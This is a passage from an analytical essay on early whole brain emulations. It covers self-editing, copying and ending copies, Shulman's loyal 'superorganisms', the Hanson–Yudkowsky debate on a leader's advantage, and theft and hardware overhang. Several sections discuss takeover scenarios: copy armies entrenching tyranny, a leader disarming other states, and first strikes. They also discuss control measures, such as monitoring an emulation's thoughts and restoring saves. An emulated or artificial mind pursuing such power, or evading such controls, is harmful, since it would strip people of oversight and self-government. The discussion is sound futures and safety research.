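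An emulation that ran too slowly would have the opposite problem. At a hundredth of human speed, it would experience only a few days with its family each year, and its children would grow up in what felt like months. Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they could deal properly with the rest of society. On the first machines, meeting that right might require faster computers rather than a speed limit.

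### Living for centuries

Hanson wrote in 1994 that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. In his book he expects them to become inflexible and have to retire within a few subjective centuries. He argues that complex systems grow rigid as they adapt to one environment, and he treats brains as another example.

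The longest human life on record is 122 years, so there is no evidence of how a human mind would change beyond that age. Evidence from old people is hard to apply to emulations, because much of their mental decline comes from damaged blood vessels and dying cells, which an accurate emulation would not suffer unless its developer simulated them. But no brain has had to store 300 years of memories. New memories might overwrite old ones, so that the emulation stayed mentally quick but forgot its childhood. Hanson expects age to bring some benefits, making older emulations calmer, more agreeable and less inclined to lie or commit crimes.

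Whether any of this matters during the transition depends on how fast emulations run. An emulation would live through 300 subjective years in 300 calendar years at human speed, 60 years at five times that speed, and less than four months at a thousand times. If emulations ran near human speed, society would have generations of warning about the problem.

An operator might go back to an earlier save whenever an emulation became less flexible. Hanson suggests that employers would invest in training only emulations saved below some critical age. The employer would get a flexible worker back, but this wouldn't help the older emulation or anyone who had befriended it since the save.

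### Editing one's own mind

The changes described so far are involuntary, but an emulation could also choose to edit its own mind. It might reduce its grief, improve its concentration or remove its fear of being switched off. A person can attempt these things with drugs, but an emulation could make a precise change throughout its brain and return to a saved state if it didn't like the result.

An emulation that edits its own mind would have trouble judging whether it likes the result. Suppose it removes its boredom with routine work. It then reports that the work is fine and sees no reason to change back, but the edit may have caused that approval. Choosing a test beforehand would help, as would letting an unedited copy or someone who knew the original decide whether to keep the edit. Any of these safeguards could still fail, since an edit could damage something nobody had thought to test.

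Small edits could also add up. Suppose each one disturbs a random 1% of a person's habits and attachments. After 100 edits, 0.99^100, or about 37%, would remain untouched. If the emulation spent a month of its own time testing each edit, all 100 would take more than eight years at human speed but about three days at a thousand times human speed. Real edits wouldn't be random, and a cautious emulation might stop after a few, but the example shows why speed and self-editing are more dangerous together than either is alone.

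Hanson, who expects only limited tweaks to work, thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, but their interest in things like art, sex or parenting could weaken. A test of ability would hardly detect that. Others, who expect larger changes to work, imagine an emulation trying random changes on copies of itself and keeping whichever copy seemed most intelligent. Because nobody would understand why that copy was more intelligent, nobody would know what else had changed, and its values might no longer be those of the person scanned.

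### Adapting, or drifting away

Hanson is optimistic because people have adapted to many kinds of life, from foraging to office work, and he expects them to adapt to emulation too. In the mature emulation society he describes, emulations need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. He also argues that productive people tend to be happier. But by that stage there has been time to select and copy people who like living as emulations, and the first emulations would not have been selected this way. A dying volunteer who wanted more time with her family might adapt far less well than Hanson's eager workaholics.

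People who worry about AI commonly expect that life as an emulation could corrupt a human mind. Even opponents of emulation research who think a true emulation would be very useful expect it to be in an extreme position, cut off from humanity and made powerful by fast, self-modified thinking. It could damage its own values by accident, or power could corrupt it. They would still accept this risk if the alternative were uncontrolled AI. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, would not trust even the best human emulation with superhuman abilities. He argues that safety would require it to be more selfless than extremely good parents are towards their children, and that humans are not naturally that selfless.

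AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* adds that nobody knows how a human mind would react to such a strange existence. As a hint of trouble, it says that people with very high IQs have more psychological disorders. This is weak support. In *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, Williams and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in a very large British health database and found no such association. In any case, a faster emulation has more time to think but is otherwise no cleverer than its original.

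The two sides disagree less about psychology than they seem to, because they imagine different lives for the emulation. The pessimistic view assumes an emulation that is very fast, free to edit itself and seldom in contact with ordinary people. None of these conditions would hold for the first emulation unless its developer created them, and the hardware needed for such speed would at first be too expensive. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If it arrives decades later, on much cheaper hardware, cost will no longer keep emulations slow, and developers will have to choose to limit their speed.

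Running an emulation near human speed would help it keep its family ties and help its colleagues notice if it began to change. Company matters almost as much as speed. The developer could start two emulations of people who already liked each other, but would have to pay for a second scan. A copy would be cheaper but would bring its own problems. Regular visits from old friends cost almost nothing and might do more good than an expensive virtual home. Hanson makes a similar point about whole societies. He thinks violence is more common between separated groups, and advises letting emulations live and work among ordinary people instead of sending them away to places such as space or the seas.

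Some of these measures conflict with security. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses the tension between making artificial minds safe and treating them well, and an early emulation would be a clear case. A cautious developer would want to watch its thoughts, restrict its contacts and restore an earlier saved version if it became hostile, but each of these measures would give a decent person a reason to become hostile.

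The right to stop may be the hardest to arrange. Hebb's students could end the experiment by asking, and Hanson expects emulations in his mature world to have a right to suicide. But an operator can restart a stopped emulation from a saved copy, so the right means little unless the operator must also delete the saved copies or hand them to someone else. Sandberg also worries that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes at all.

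Acting on every deletion request immediately would also be a mistake. The locked-in patients tended to be happier the longer they had lived with their condition, so an emulation that asks to be deleted in its first week might feel differently after a year. Pausing it wouldn't help it adjust, because it experiences nothing while paused, but a waiting period would force it to live through what it wants to end. The fairest arrangement might be for the person being scanned to decide beforehand how long the emulation should have to try before it can be deleted, and for someone other than the developer to hold those instructions.

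## How would the first emulations treat their own copies?

Instructions about deleting an emulation become harder to follow once it has copies, because deleting one leaves others with the same name, childhood and promises. Making a copy costs far less than making another original, so the early population may consist of many copies of a few people. A dozen originals with a hundred copies each would make 1,200 running emulations with only twelve personalities. If one of the twelve couldn't tolerate its own copies, a hundred emulations would have the same problem.

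Running all 1,200 at once would take 24 million GPUs on present estimates, so that is some way off. But an operator with enough hardware for just one emulation could run short-lived copies in sequence, ending one each hour and starting another from the same save, for a total of 8,760 copies in a year. An emulation's attitude to its copies therefore matters as soon as there is hardware to run one emulation.

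### Deciding to make a copy

Hanson compares an emulation deciding whether to make a copy to a person deciding whether to have a child. The emulation would consider the cost, the life the copy could afford, and how much it wanted someone like itself around. He finds it hard to predict whether emulations would want copies more or less than people want children. A copy would be company, but it would also compete with the original for the same work.

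In symbols, his contract lawyer agrees to a copy if

w + rE ≥ m

where w is the copy's yearly wage, E is the wealth it starts with, r is the interest rate and m is the lowest yearly income that would make its life worth living. E is negative if the copy starts in debt. A copy that earns $200,000, needs $150,000 and pays 5% interest could owe up to $1 million and still be glad to exist.

The earliest copies would fail this test badly, because their hardware would cost so much that they would exist only where somebody else wanted one enough to pay for it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that humans will at first control which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake, and that they will act out of self-interest unless morality or law stops them. In the comments under another Econlib post by Caplan, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, citing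 stockholders' limited control over the firms they own. His comparison suits an emulation that has managed a business for years and knows things its owners don't, but not a copy that lives for an hour and has no such advantage.

Even a selfish developer has a reason to ask an emulation's permission before copying it. If the emulation refuses and the developer copies it anyway, the copy will remember refusing, and both workers will resent the developer.

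### Who keeps the spouse?

To keep his example simple, Hanson lets the emulation that was already running keep its unique possessions and exclusive ties, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, while the copy starts without them. This rule only works if one of them was running first. If a developer starts two emulations from the same scan at the same moment, both may remember marrying the same person, and neither was running before the other.

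Ordinary people also treat these cases differently. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked online participants to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original was still alive and the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87% said only the original was them and the other 13% said both were.

Another of their experiments used a story about a man called Derek, whose teleporter scans him, leaves his house empty, and produces one man at a friend's house and another at a relative's. This time 62% of participants said that both men were Derek. A separate group read that both men came home that evening, and 57% of them said that both could get into bed with Derek's wife.

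Weaver and Turri had already tried several versions of this story in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. In one, a man steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife while another steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother, and 70% of participants said that Derek hugged both. In another, the two men stay on their separate planets for a second, an hour or a week. The length of the stay made no difference, and 77% said that Derek was on both planets.

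Weaver and Turri conclude that people don't follow a rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. De Freitas and Rips suspect that people choose "both" because the two men have equal claims, and that hardly anyone can really think of one person as two. They asked 103 people to imagine being in two houses at once, and only 26% reported feeling like two consciousnesses. The others imagined something like a split screen, flipped between the houses, or saw one scene laid over the other.

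De Freitas and Rips also think the drop from 62% to 57% shows that people are more careful when their answer has practical consequences. Their statistical model supports this, but with only about 130 people in each group, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Most people still said both men could share the bed.

Copies of an emulation could divide savings more easily than a marriage. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked 704 Americans to imagine an accident that would split them into two people, and to decide beforehand how to divide $100,000 in compensation between the two. Each person would inherit some of the participant's body, personality, memories, friends and possessions, and would get the rest from a stranger. Participants gave more to whoever had their memories and personality. When one person had the memories and the other had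 the personality, more than half of participants split the money roughly equally. Two copies of an emulation would have the same memories and personality, which suggests an even split, although some participants who divided the money equally may have wanted only to be fair to two strangers.

An emulation could decide who gets things that can't be divided, such as a marriage, by tossing a coin before the copying, when it does not yet know which of the two it will be. Both would remember agreeing to this, though the one that lost would still miss the spouse. Hanson also suggests copying whole teams that work well together. Copying both partners in an emulated couple would leave everyone with a partner, but it would double the hardware cost and would not help an emulation whose spouse was still biological.

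### Forgetting a party, or dying

A short-lived copy has more to lose than a spouse. Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work in the mature emulation world he describes. An emulation would make one at the start of the working day, many tasks would take about an hour, and employers would cut their costs by a factor of two or three. This is roughly what one would expect, since an emulation that works eight hours a day leaves its hardware unproductive for the other sixteen, while a series of rested copies can work around the clock. The temptation to use short-lived copies would be greatest on early machines, because at $40,000 an hour, eight hours of sleep would cost $320,000.

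Short-lived copies could also keep secrets. Two emulations could each put a copy into a sealed "safe", let the copies discuss confidential matters, and receive only a yes or no before both copies ended.

The drawback of short-lived copies is that what they learn is lost when they end. An Econlib reader asked why anyone would keep an emulated chef running once it had invented the recipe. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

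Would a copy accept being ended? Hanson's 1994 essay compares it to being too drunk at a party to remember it afterwards. The emulation loses only what has happened since the copying. In his book, emulations regard the copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Others would call it a death, however short the copy's life had been. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, explains Hanson's word "end" as "die".

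A familiar case supports Hanson's view. A patient sedated for a minor operation may chat with the surgeon and remember none of it the next day, and nobody mourns the person who chatted. But that same patient wakes up afterwards. The copy is wide awake at five o'clock and knows things that nobody else will remember, and a different emulation carries on without it. A compromise is to say that the loss grows with the time since the copying, from very little after an hour to a great deal after ten years.

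These beliefs would lead emulations to accept quite different offers:

| Offer | If ending is like forgetting | If ending is a death |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a contract for an hour, then end | Accepts, and may prefer it to a tiring day | Refuses, or asks the operator to archive the copy |
| Undo a failed edit by restoring yesterday's save | Accepts | Objects if the edited version wants to go on |
| Send a copy on a venture that will probably bankrupt it and cost it its hardware | Accepts if the possible profit is large enough | Declines |
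| Do dangerous work with a recent backup | Accepts | Takes only the risks it would take without a backup |

The emulation that agrees in the morning to have its copy ended that afternoon does not have to face the ending itself. In De Freitas and Rips's first experiment, 6% of participants said that the copy was them. When the story described what it was like to wake up as the copy, this rose to 33%. Participants answered a question about identity, not willingness to die, but the result suggests that a copy could feel differently about the agreement once it knew it was the copy.

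If every copy spent its last minute begging to continue, the surviving emulation that had agreed to make them would remember none of it and, unless told, might agree again the next morning. The operator could ask each copy to leave the emulation a message. Because the copies all start from the same save, the first few messages would be good evidence of how later copies would feel.

An emulation that regards ending a copy as death might accept archiving it instead, but only if somebody was likely to restart it. Hanson also suggests that copies could retire by running very slowly, which would be cheap in the mature emulation world he describes but expensive on early hardware.

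### Copies that would die for one another

If an emulation accepts its own ending, a family of its copies can do things that ordinary groups can't. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, calls such a family a superorganism: a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the aims they share. He describes how such a family could produce workers it trusts:

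1. An operator saves an emulation whose motives and loyalties seem suitable.
2. Testers start copies from that save and examine them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software.
3. If the results are good, the family makes as many working copies as it needs from the same save.
4. Each copy agrees to end after a limited time, and a fresh one takes its place.

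The tests help predict how every later copy will behave, because all copies start with the same motives. Ending copies early matters because experience can change a person's values. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance per day of permanently turning against the family. After three years, about two-thirds of the copies would have turned, but replacing them with fresh copies every morning would keep the share at about one in a thousand.

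With this method, any flaw that the tests missed would be present in every copy. An outsider who deceived one copy could use the same trick the next day on a replacement with no memory of it.

Shulman expects large gains in productivity. The family could save an emulation at its most alert and use a copy of that state for each short task, which might multiply the family's output severalfold. It could teach thousands of copies by different methods, then copy the best pupil to make the next generation. It could also limit its numbers without patents or copyright, since its members would not make unauthorised copies for private gain.

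Shulman thinks such groups could form in several ways, starting with beliefs some people already hold. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, slightly more philosophers thought a person survives teletransportation than thought the person dies, the reverse of the result described earlier. He points out that the question was about a person's successor, not another copy running alongside them.

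An emulation that regards a copy's ending as death might still accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Training could strengthen this willingness, and even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to allow it. If emulation A is about to be copied into B and C, and cares about both equally, it will want them to care about each other.

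Competition could then spread these groups. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage in productivity lets a family outbid everyone else for computers, and a country that bans such families may fall behind one that allows them. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That prospect would horrify ordinary people, but to a superorganism that could replace its losses, it would be no worse than the routine ending of copies.

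One family of loyal copies could staff an entire army, police force and civil service. Shulman says this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. Joint teams of copies from rival states might also help those states keep agreements by inspecting both countries. Operators could regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier save so that they took no secrets home. He advises people to shape the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation before competition shapes them.

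### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that the benefits of sharing values outweigh the drawbacks. He observes that loyalty is often strong within a team or firm but much weaker across a nation or the world. Groups also have other ways to coordinate, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

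He also worries that copies doing different jobs will adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A family of copies that keeps returning to a single saved copy loses those adaptations, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Since people already fit well into loyal teams, he suspects that making minds even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

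Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources, and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers long lived under a similar threat, starvation. Families of copies would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family would cost little more.

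He concedes in an endnote that it will often be efficient to train one emulation intensely and copy it for a wide range of jobs, and that those copies will coordinate a bit better because they will find it easier to agree on values. But he sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

This does not refute Shulman's basic method. A family could probably get reliable workers from a well-tested save. But Shulman does not show that this would lead to a single power ruling the world. Ten thousand identical guards may trust one another, but they might still have to deal with engineers, judges and owners copied from other people.

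Hanson's point about learning is stronger for some jobs than for others. An employer might not want a guard or an inspector to learn much, for example. Shulman had already suggested making new saves after a copy has learned what a task requires, so a family could keep one save for tax law and another for patents. The two lines would become less alike as they learned, and somebody would have to keep retesting their loyalty.

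Contracts would help the first emulations less than Hanson suggests, because a copy may be unable to enforce a contract in court. The operator could still hold the copy to it by switching the copy off.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out another problem for Shulman. Copies that each put themselves first would gain little from sharing that value, since each would want the last free computer for itself. A superorganism needs an original who already cares about something other than personal survival, because copying alone doesn't create that concern.

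If copies could merge again, most of Hanson's objection about learning would disappear. *Coalescing Minds* (Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, 2012) describes artificial connections between brains that might only improve communication or might join two minds into one, like split-brain surgery in reverse. People might also share memories without merging permanently, so a short-lived copy could pass on its memories instead of losing them. But merging would probably come much later than copying, because engineers would need to know how brains store memories, which they don't need to know to emulate a mind.

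### Before there are any customs

During the transition period, copies would have had little time to grow apart. A year after copying, two emulations of a forty-year-old would share 40 of their 41 years of experience. They would get each other's jokes and see through each other's excuses. They would also want the same office and friends, and both would want the evening call with their daughter.

In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. In the mature emulation society his book describes, families discourage arguments and competition among their members, and emulations trust their families more than people today trust relatives or identical twins. The first copies would have no such habits to inherit, and nobody would yet know which personalities got along with their own copies.

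Some rules would be fairly easy to work out. A promise made before the copying seems to bind both emulations, because both remember making it, while a later promise binds only the one who made it. Other rules would be arbitrary, such as which copy keeps the name. The most urgent rule would concern further copying. If every emulation copied itself once a month, one emulation would become a family of 4,096 after a year. Hanson suggests that some families would make these decisions centrally, so that no member could make copies on its own. In the first years, the price of hardware would limit copying in much the same way.

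How often someone had to decide whether to end a copy would depend on the developer. A client who paid to go on living would probably want one running emulation and several backups, since a second running copy would have an equal claim to the money. A medical programme might end copies most often, even though it never used them as workers. It would have to run ten copies of the patient to compare ten treatments from the same save, and it might keep only one afterwards.

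A state would have the most use for Shulman's method, and could try it on a small scale once it had one officer willing to end after each shift. Copies of that officer could guard the hardware or watch the staff. An AI safety project would gain less, because its researchers would need to build up knowledge over years. Copies of its best researcher would also be poor reviewers of one another's plans, because they would share blind spots, though the project might still be tempted to use them that way.

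## Would the first developer keep its lead, or would access spread?

A state that staffs its guard posts with copies of one trusted officer has an advantage only until other states can do the same. In late 2008, Hanson, Shulman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how long that would take. They had no emulations to observe, so they argued from economics and history. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement).

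### How far ahead would the leader be?

Hanson expected several competitors. He thought a trillion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worthwhile for society, but that nobody who controlled that much money would believe the people asking for it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and eventually one would produce an emulation that was sane and willing to cooperate.

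Hanson could not see how the first group to emulate a brain would be much more than a year ahead. There are probably not many ways to do it, so rivals would already be trying something similar, and news of a success would bring them money. The leader would spend its year making the emulation cheaper to run. It would start selling once an emulation cost less to run than people earned in some profession, but regulators and customers might take months or years to accept it. By then, another group might have been first to sell, and a third might be first to make emulations very cheap. The winners could earn trillions, and a leading country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

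His main evidence was that inventions spread to others. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned, but the neighbours of early farmers and factory owners could copy them. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. This comparison is weaker than the one with farmers because Engelbart's tools still needed human engineers to use them, whereas an emulation could do the engineering itself.

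*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008) argues that once emulations cost less than skilled staff, the leader will use emulated engineers to develop better emulations. These engineers can study at high speed and then be copied, so the project will run short of computers before experts.

He also expected governments to step in. He very much doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it with a private firm, and thought governments would sooner let citizens own nuclear missiles. He noted that the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but kept them better from the Nazis. A project staffed by copies of loyal people might therefore leak very little. Hanson answered that a firm seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such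 people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal".

Yudkowsky also questioned Hanson's expectation that developers could fairly easily cut the cost of an emulation by several orders of magnitude. He asked how they could do this without understanding the mind they were simplifying. If they could do it without driving the emulation insane, he thought, they could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would come from leaving some of it out. That is plausible, but the savings would then stop once only the necessary detail was left.

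At present prices, Hanson's figure of dozens of competitors looks too high. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars falls between Hanson's two cost figures, which suggests a handful of projects at most. Rivals would also be slower to catch up than Hanson assumed, because much of the work is physical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the sceptical estimate from 2026, calculates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A rival that learned every secret on the day of the announcement would still need that year of scanning, unless it had already started.

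On the other hand, the hardest part of the science might have to be done only once. The same estimate suggests that people differ mostly in their brains' wiring and much less in the rules by which their neurons change. If so, the second developer could reuse the rules the first one found and would need only a brain, a scan and enough computers.

### Does the leader get cheaper researchers?

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion" because it ignored opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing instead of selling it. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for its work. A leader that puts 1,000 of these engineers on its own research for 2,000 hours each gives up $400 million in fees, which is also what a rival would pay to hire them. Renting out engineers makes the leader richer, but anyone else with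 money can also invest in research.

Hanson added that if firms saved so much by buying from themselves, they would form large cooperatives to buy from one another at cost. Conglomerates could already do this, but he said they usually run more efficiently when broken into smaller firms.

Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Shulman's better answer was that the leader doesn't have to rent out its engineers. While only the leader knows how to make cheap emulations, it can do much more research than a rival for the same money. Selling the technology early would end this advantage, because the secret would get out.

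The economist James Miller argued that the rival firm could raise whatever money it needed if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman accepted this only where lenders trust the courts to enforce repayment and trust the government not to seize the firm.

Hanson is right about a leader that rents its emulations to anyone, but his argument doesn't cover one that refuses to rent to rivals. Refusing them need not cost the leader much. Yudkowsky noted that many information companies sell a service and keep their source code private. Similarly, a developer could rent out emulated lawyers from its own data centre and keep its emulated engineers to itself, so the profit motive alone does not guarantee that access will spread.

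But Shulman's argument applies only once an emulation costs less than a human expert, and at $40,000 an hour that is a long way off. By then, rivals could probably rent AI researchers for even less, so the leader would gain little from a private supply of emulated engineers.

### Shulman's model of growth

Shulman used three quantities to describe how fast the leader might improve:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving emulations.
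- h is the amount of hardware the project has, which he treats as fixed in the short run.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on s, because better knowledge makes emulations more efficient.

The project runs h × e researchers, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

For example, suppose e = s/1000 and the project starts with 1,000 researcher-years of knowledge, so each unit of hardware initially runs one researcher. With h = 100, there are initially 100 researchers, and knowledge grows at 10% a year, doubling every ln 2/0.1 years, or about 6.9 years. With h = 1,000, it doubles every 8.3 months.

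Now suppose that efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, so that e = √(s/1000). The project starts with the same number of researchers, but the solution is now

s = 1000 · (1 + ht/2000)²

where t is the time in years. This is quadratic growth, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With h = 100, the first takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6.

If efficiency rises faster than knowledge, growth speeds up without limit. With e = (s/1000)², the equation gives infinite knowledge after ten years when h = 100 and after one year when h = 1,000. This case best fits the term "explosion", but the equation must stop applying before then because no real project could reach infinite knowledge.

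| Efficiency | Knowledge after ten years, h = 100 | Knowledge after ten years, h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e = √(s/1000) | 2.25 times the start | 36 times |
| e = s/1000 | 2.7 times | about 22,000 times |
| e = (s/1000)² | infinite at year 10 | infinite at year 1 |

Shulman wrote that ten times more hardware could turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion. In these examples, the extra hardware only makes growth ten times faster, and e determines whether growth is quadratic or exponential. Hanson predicted that easy savings would come first and hard ones later, which means e would rise steeply and then level off. Once e stops rising, the project has the same number of researchers every year, so knowledge grows by the same amount each year.

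A project could tell from its own records which case it was in, but outsiders would know only what the developer published. Each time its total research effort doubled, the project would check how many more emulations the same computers could run. Twice as many would point to exponential growth, about 41% more to quadratic growth, and more than twice as many to an explosion. Work on flies and mice would provide some early figures, though ways of reducing the computing needed to emulate a fly might not work for a person.

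The model probably overstates the speed of growth because it treats all researcher-years as equal. Sandberg's post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, since experiments take time and some can't begin until others finish. This objection applies strongly to emulation research because much of it involves living tissue.

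Hardware is an even tighter limit at present. Shulman imagined a government giving the project a large share of its country's computers, enough for "many millions of copies". On the sceptical estimate, all the high-end AI chips that forecasters expected to exist at the end of 2026 would run about 2,000 emulations. Running millions would require far more chips, or emulations that need at least a thousand times less computing power.

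The model also helps show how much Hanson's one-year lead would matter if the leader and its closest rival had equal hardware, followed the same curve and learned nothing from each other. If e = s/1000, a year's lead means about 10% more knowledge with h = 100 and 2.7 times as much with h = 1,000, and the ratio never shrinks. In the square-root case with h = 1,000, the leader starts with 2.25 times as much knowledge as its rival but is only 17% ahead ten years later. Hanson and Shulman could therefore agree about the length of the lead and still disagree about whether it mattered.

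### Stolen scans and stolen computers

A rival that couldn't match the leader's work might steal it. Shulman expects the incentive to steal emulations to be greater than for any software today, because labour is a much bigger part of most firms' costs than software is. Hanson imagined emulations so worried about theft that they might live in physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

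In the early years, a thief would need a lot of money to run a stolen emulation. The sceptical estimate puts the essential wiring data for one brain at about 2 petabytes, which would take about 18 days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. An insider could carry it out on about 70 large hard drives. Running it would then take 20,000 GPUs. A criminal gang could hardly manage that, but a foreign government could, and it would save the billions of dollars that a new scan costs. Copies of the scanned person would then be working for two governments, and the person might not have consented to work for the second.

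Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers from unauthorised use, but they expect it to be more destabilising for world politics if computing time is easy to steal. This makes sense because hardware would otherwise limit how many copies anyone could run. A group that could take over other people's data centres could multiply its emulations without paying for the hardware, and a government that feared this might strike first.

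Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to openness. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology makes it safer, because no developer can keep the methods to itself and outsiders can look for faults. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publishing may be more dangerous, since thieves would know how to use what they steal. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively think good security is achievable, so they favour open research and open-source software.

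A developer could publish its code and still keep the brain scans secret. The scans contain a person's memories, which that person may have wanted to keep private. Publishing the code also makes it more important to guard the scans, because a thief would then need to steal only the scans.

Carboncopies, which also expects early emulation to be open-source, is less worried about misuse. It argues that anyone planning large-scale destruction with emulations would stand out because of their electricity use and hardware purchases, unless they worked inside one of the few large data centres, which are constantly monitored. This argument is reasonable while one emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, which would draw about 14 megawatts even without cooling. It becomes weaker as hardware improves, and monitoring would offer little protection against a government or company that owns the data centre.

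### Why a late arrival could be more sudden

How many copies the first developer could run at first depends on which part of the technology arrives last. If it is computing power, the first emulation will use about as much hardware as anyone can afford, and more copies will have to wait for cheaper chips. If it is brain science, chips will have become cheaper in the meantime, and there would already be enough hardware to run many copies or very fast ones.

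*Why early singularities are softer* calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". The post is mainly about AI but says the same problem applies to emulations. It warns that a sudden breakthrough would give the first developer a large advantage and tempt everyone to cut corners on safety.

As a rough example, running one emulation at human speed for a year would now cost about $350 million, so a developer with $3.5 billion a year for hardware could run ten. If the price of computing halved every three years for the next 30 years, the same budget would run about 10,000. The developer would go from none to 10,000 almost at once, and society would have no time to get used to ten first.

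Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely this is. He drew random dates for when hardware, scanning and neuroscience would each be good enough, took the latest of the three as the date of the first emulation, and repeated this 100,000 times.

| Last to arrive | Share of cases | What the first years would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | A million dollars buys one emulation at most, and people have seen working animal emulations for years |
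| Neuroscience | 35% | The breakthrough may come suddenly, after a long period with little visible progress |
| Scanning | 8% | A few scanned brains may supply many emulations |

When neuroscience or scanning came last, a million dollars often bought up to a thousand emulations, but in about a quarter of cases it bought several billion or more. Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect his guesses. When he used different data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of successful cases and hardware in 32%.

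Neuroscience now looks more likely to be the last requirement met than it did in his main results. Mapping is getting cheaper, but predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure remains an unsolved problem. If solving it takes until the 2060s, there could be much more hardware by then than the first emulations need. But AI companies might be using most of it, and they would want a high price to give it up.

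Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. With cheap hardware, the first few emulations could be copied widely and run fast before anybody else was scanned. They would soon have more experience and lower costs than newcomers, and employers would already know how well they worked. He thought a ban would not prevent emulation, because without a world government or a strong treaty some country would go ahead anyway, and the ban would only give computers more time to improve. He concluded that people who want an equal transition should try to speed emulation up.

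Hanson's argument applies more clearly to the people scanned than to the developers. Cheap hardware lets the leader run more copies, but it also makes it easier for a second developer to start. The cost of a new scan protects the people scanned first, so cheaper scanning might do more for equality than faster progress on everything. He also doesn't discuss how a delay could be used. Governments might spend those years agreeing on inspections, though they might just as easily forget about the subject.

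Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them could also prevent a world of very few originals. If hundreds of scans were in storage when the neuroscience was ready, emulations of hundreds of different people could be started at about the same time. They consider this prediction weaker than their others. It would also mean spending a fortune on scans that might lack something essential, and the brains would no longer exist.

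### One holder, a few rivals or broad access

Access could settle into three broad patterns, and each would give early emulations a different sort of life.

| | One holder | A few rivals | Broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | One to perhaps a dozen, all chosen by the same people | A few for each developer, probably from different countries | Hundreds or more if scans are cheap, otherwise many copies of a few |
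| Freedom | Whatever the holder allows | Closely guarded, with a small chance of defecting | Able to change employer or host, but easier to steal |
| Conduct towards outsiders | Anything from restraint to conquest | Spying and racing, or treaties with inspections | Mostly trade, with some abuse that nobody can stop |

If only one group has emulations, the outcome depends almost entirely on who that group is. Shulman thought that a government with a large enough lead could disarm every other country. He pointed out that social democrats or libertarians, and not only a dictator, might run such a project, and that they might use it to end dictatorships. Emulations that disagreed with the group would have nowhere else to go, so a group that wanted their honest advice would have to protect their right to refuse orders.

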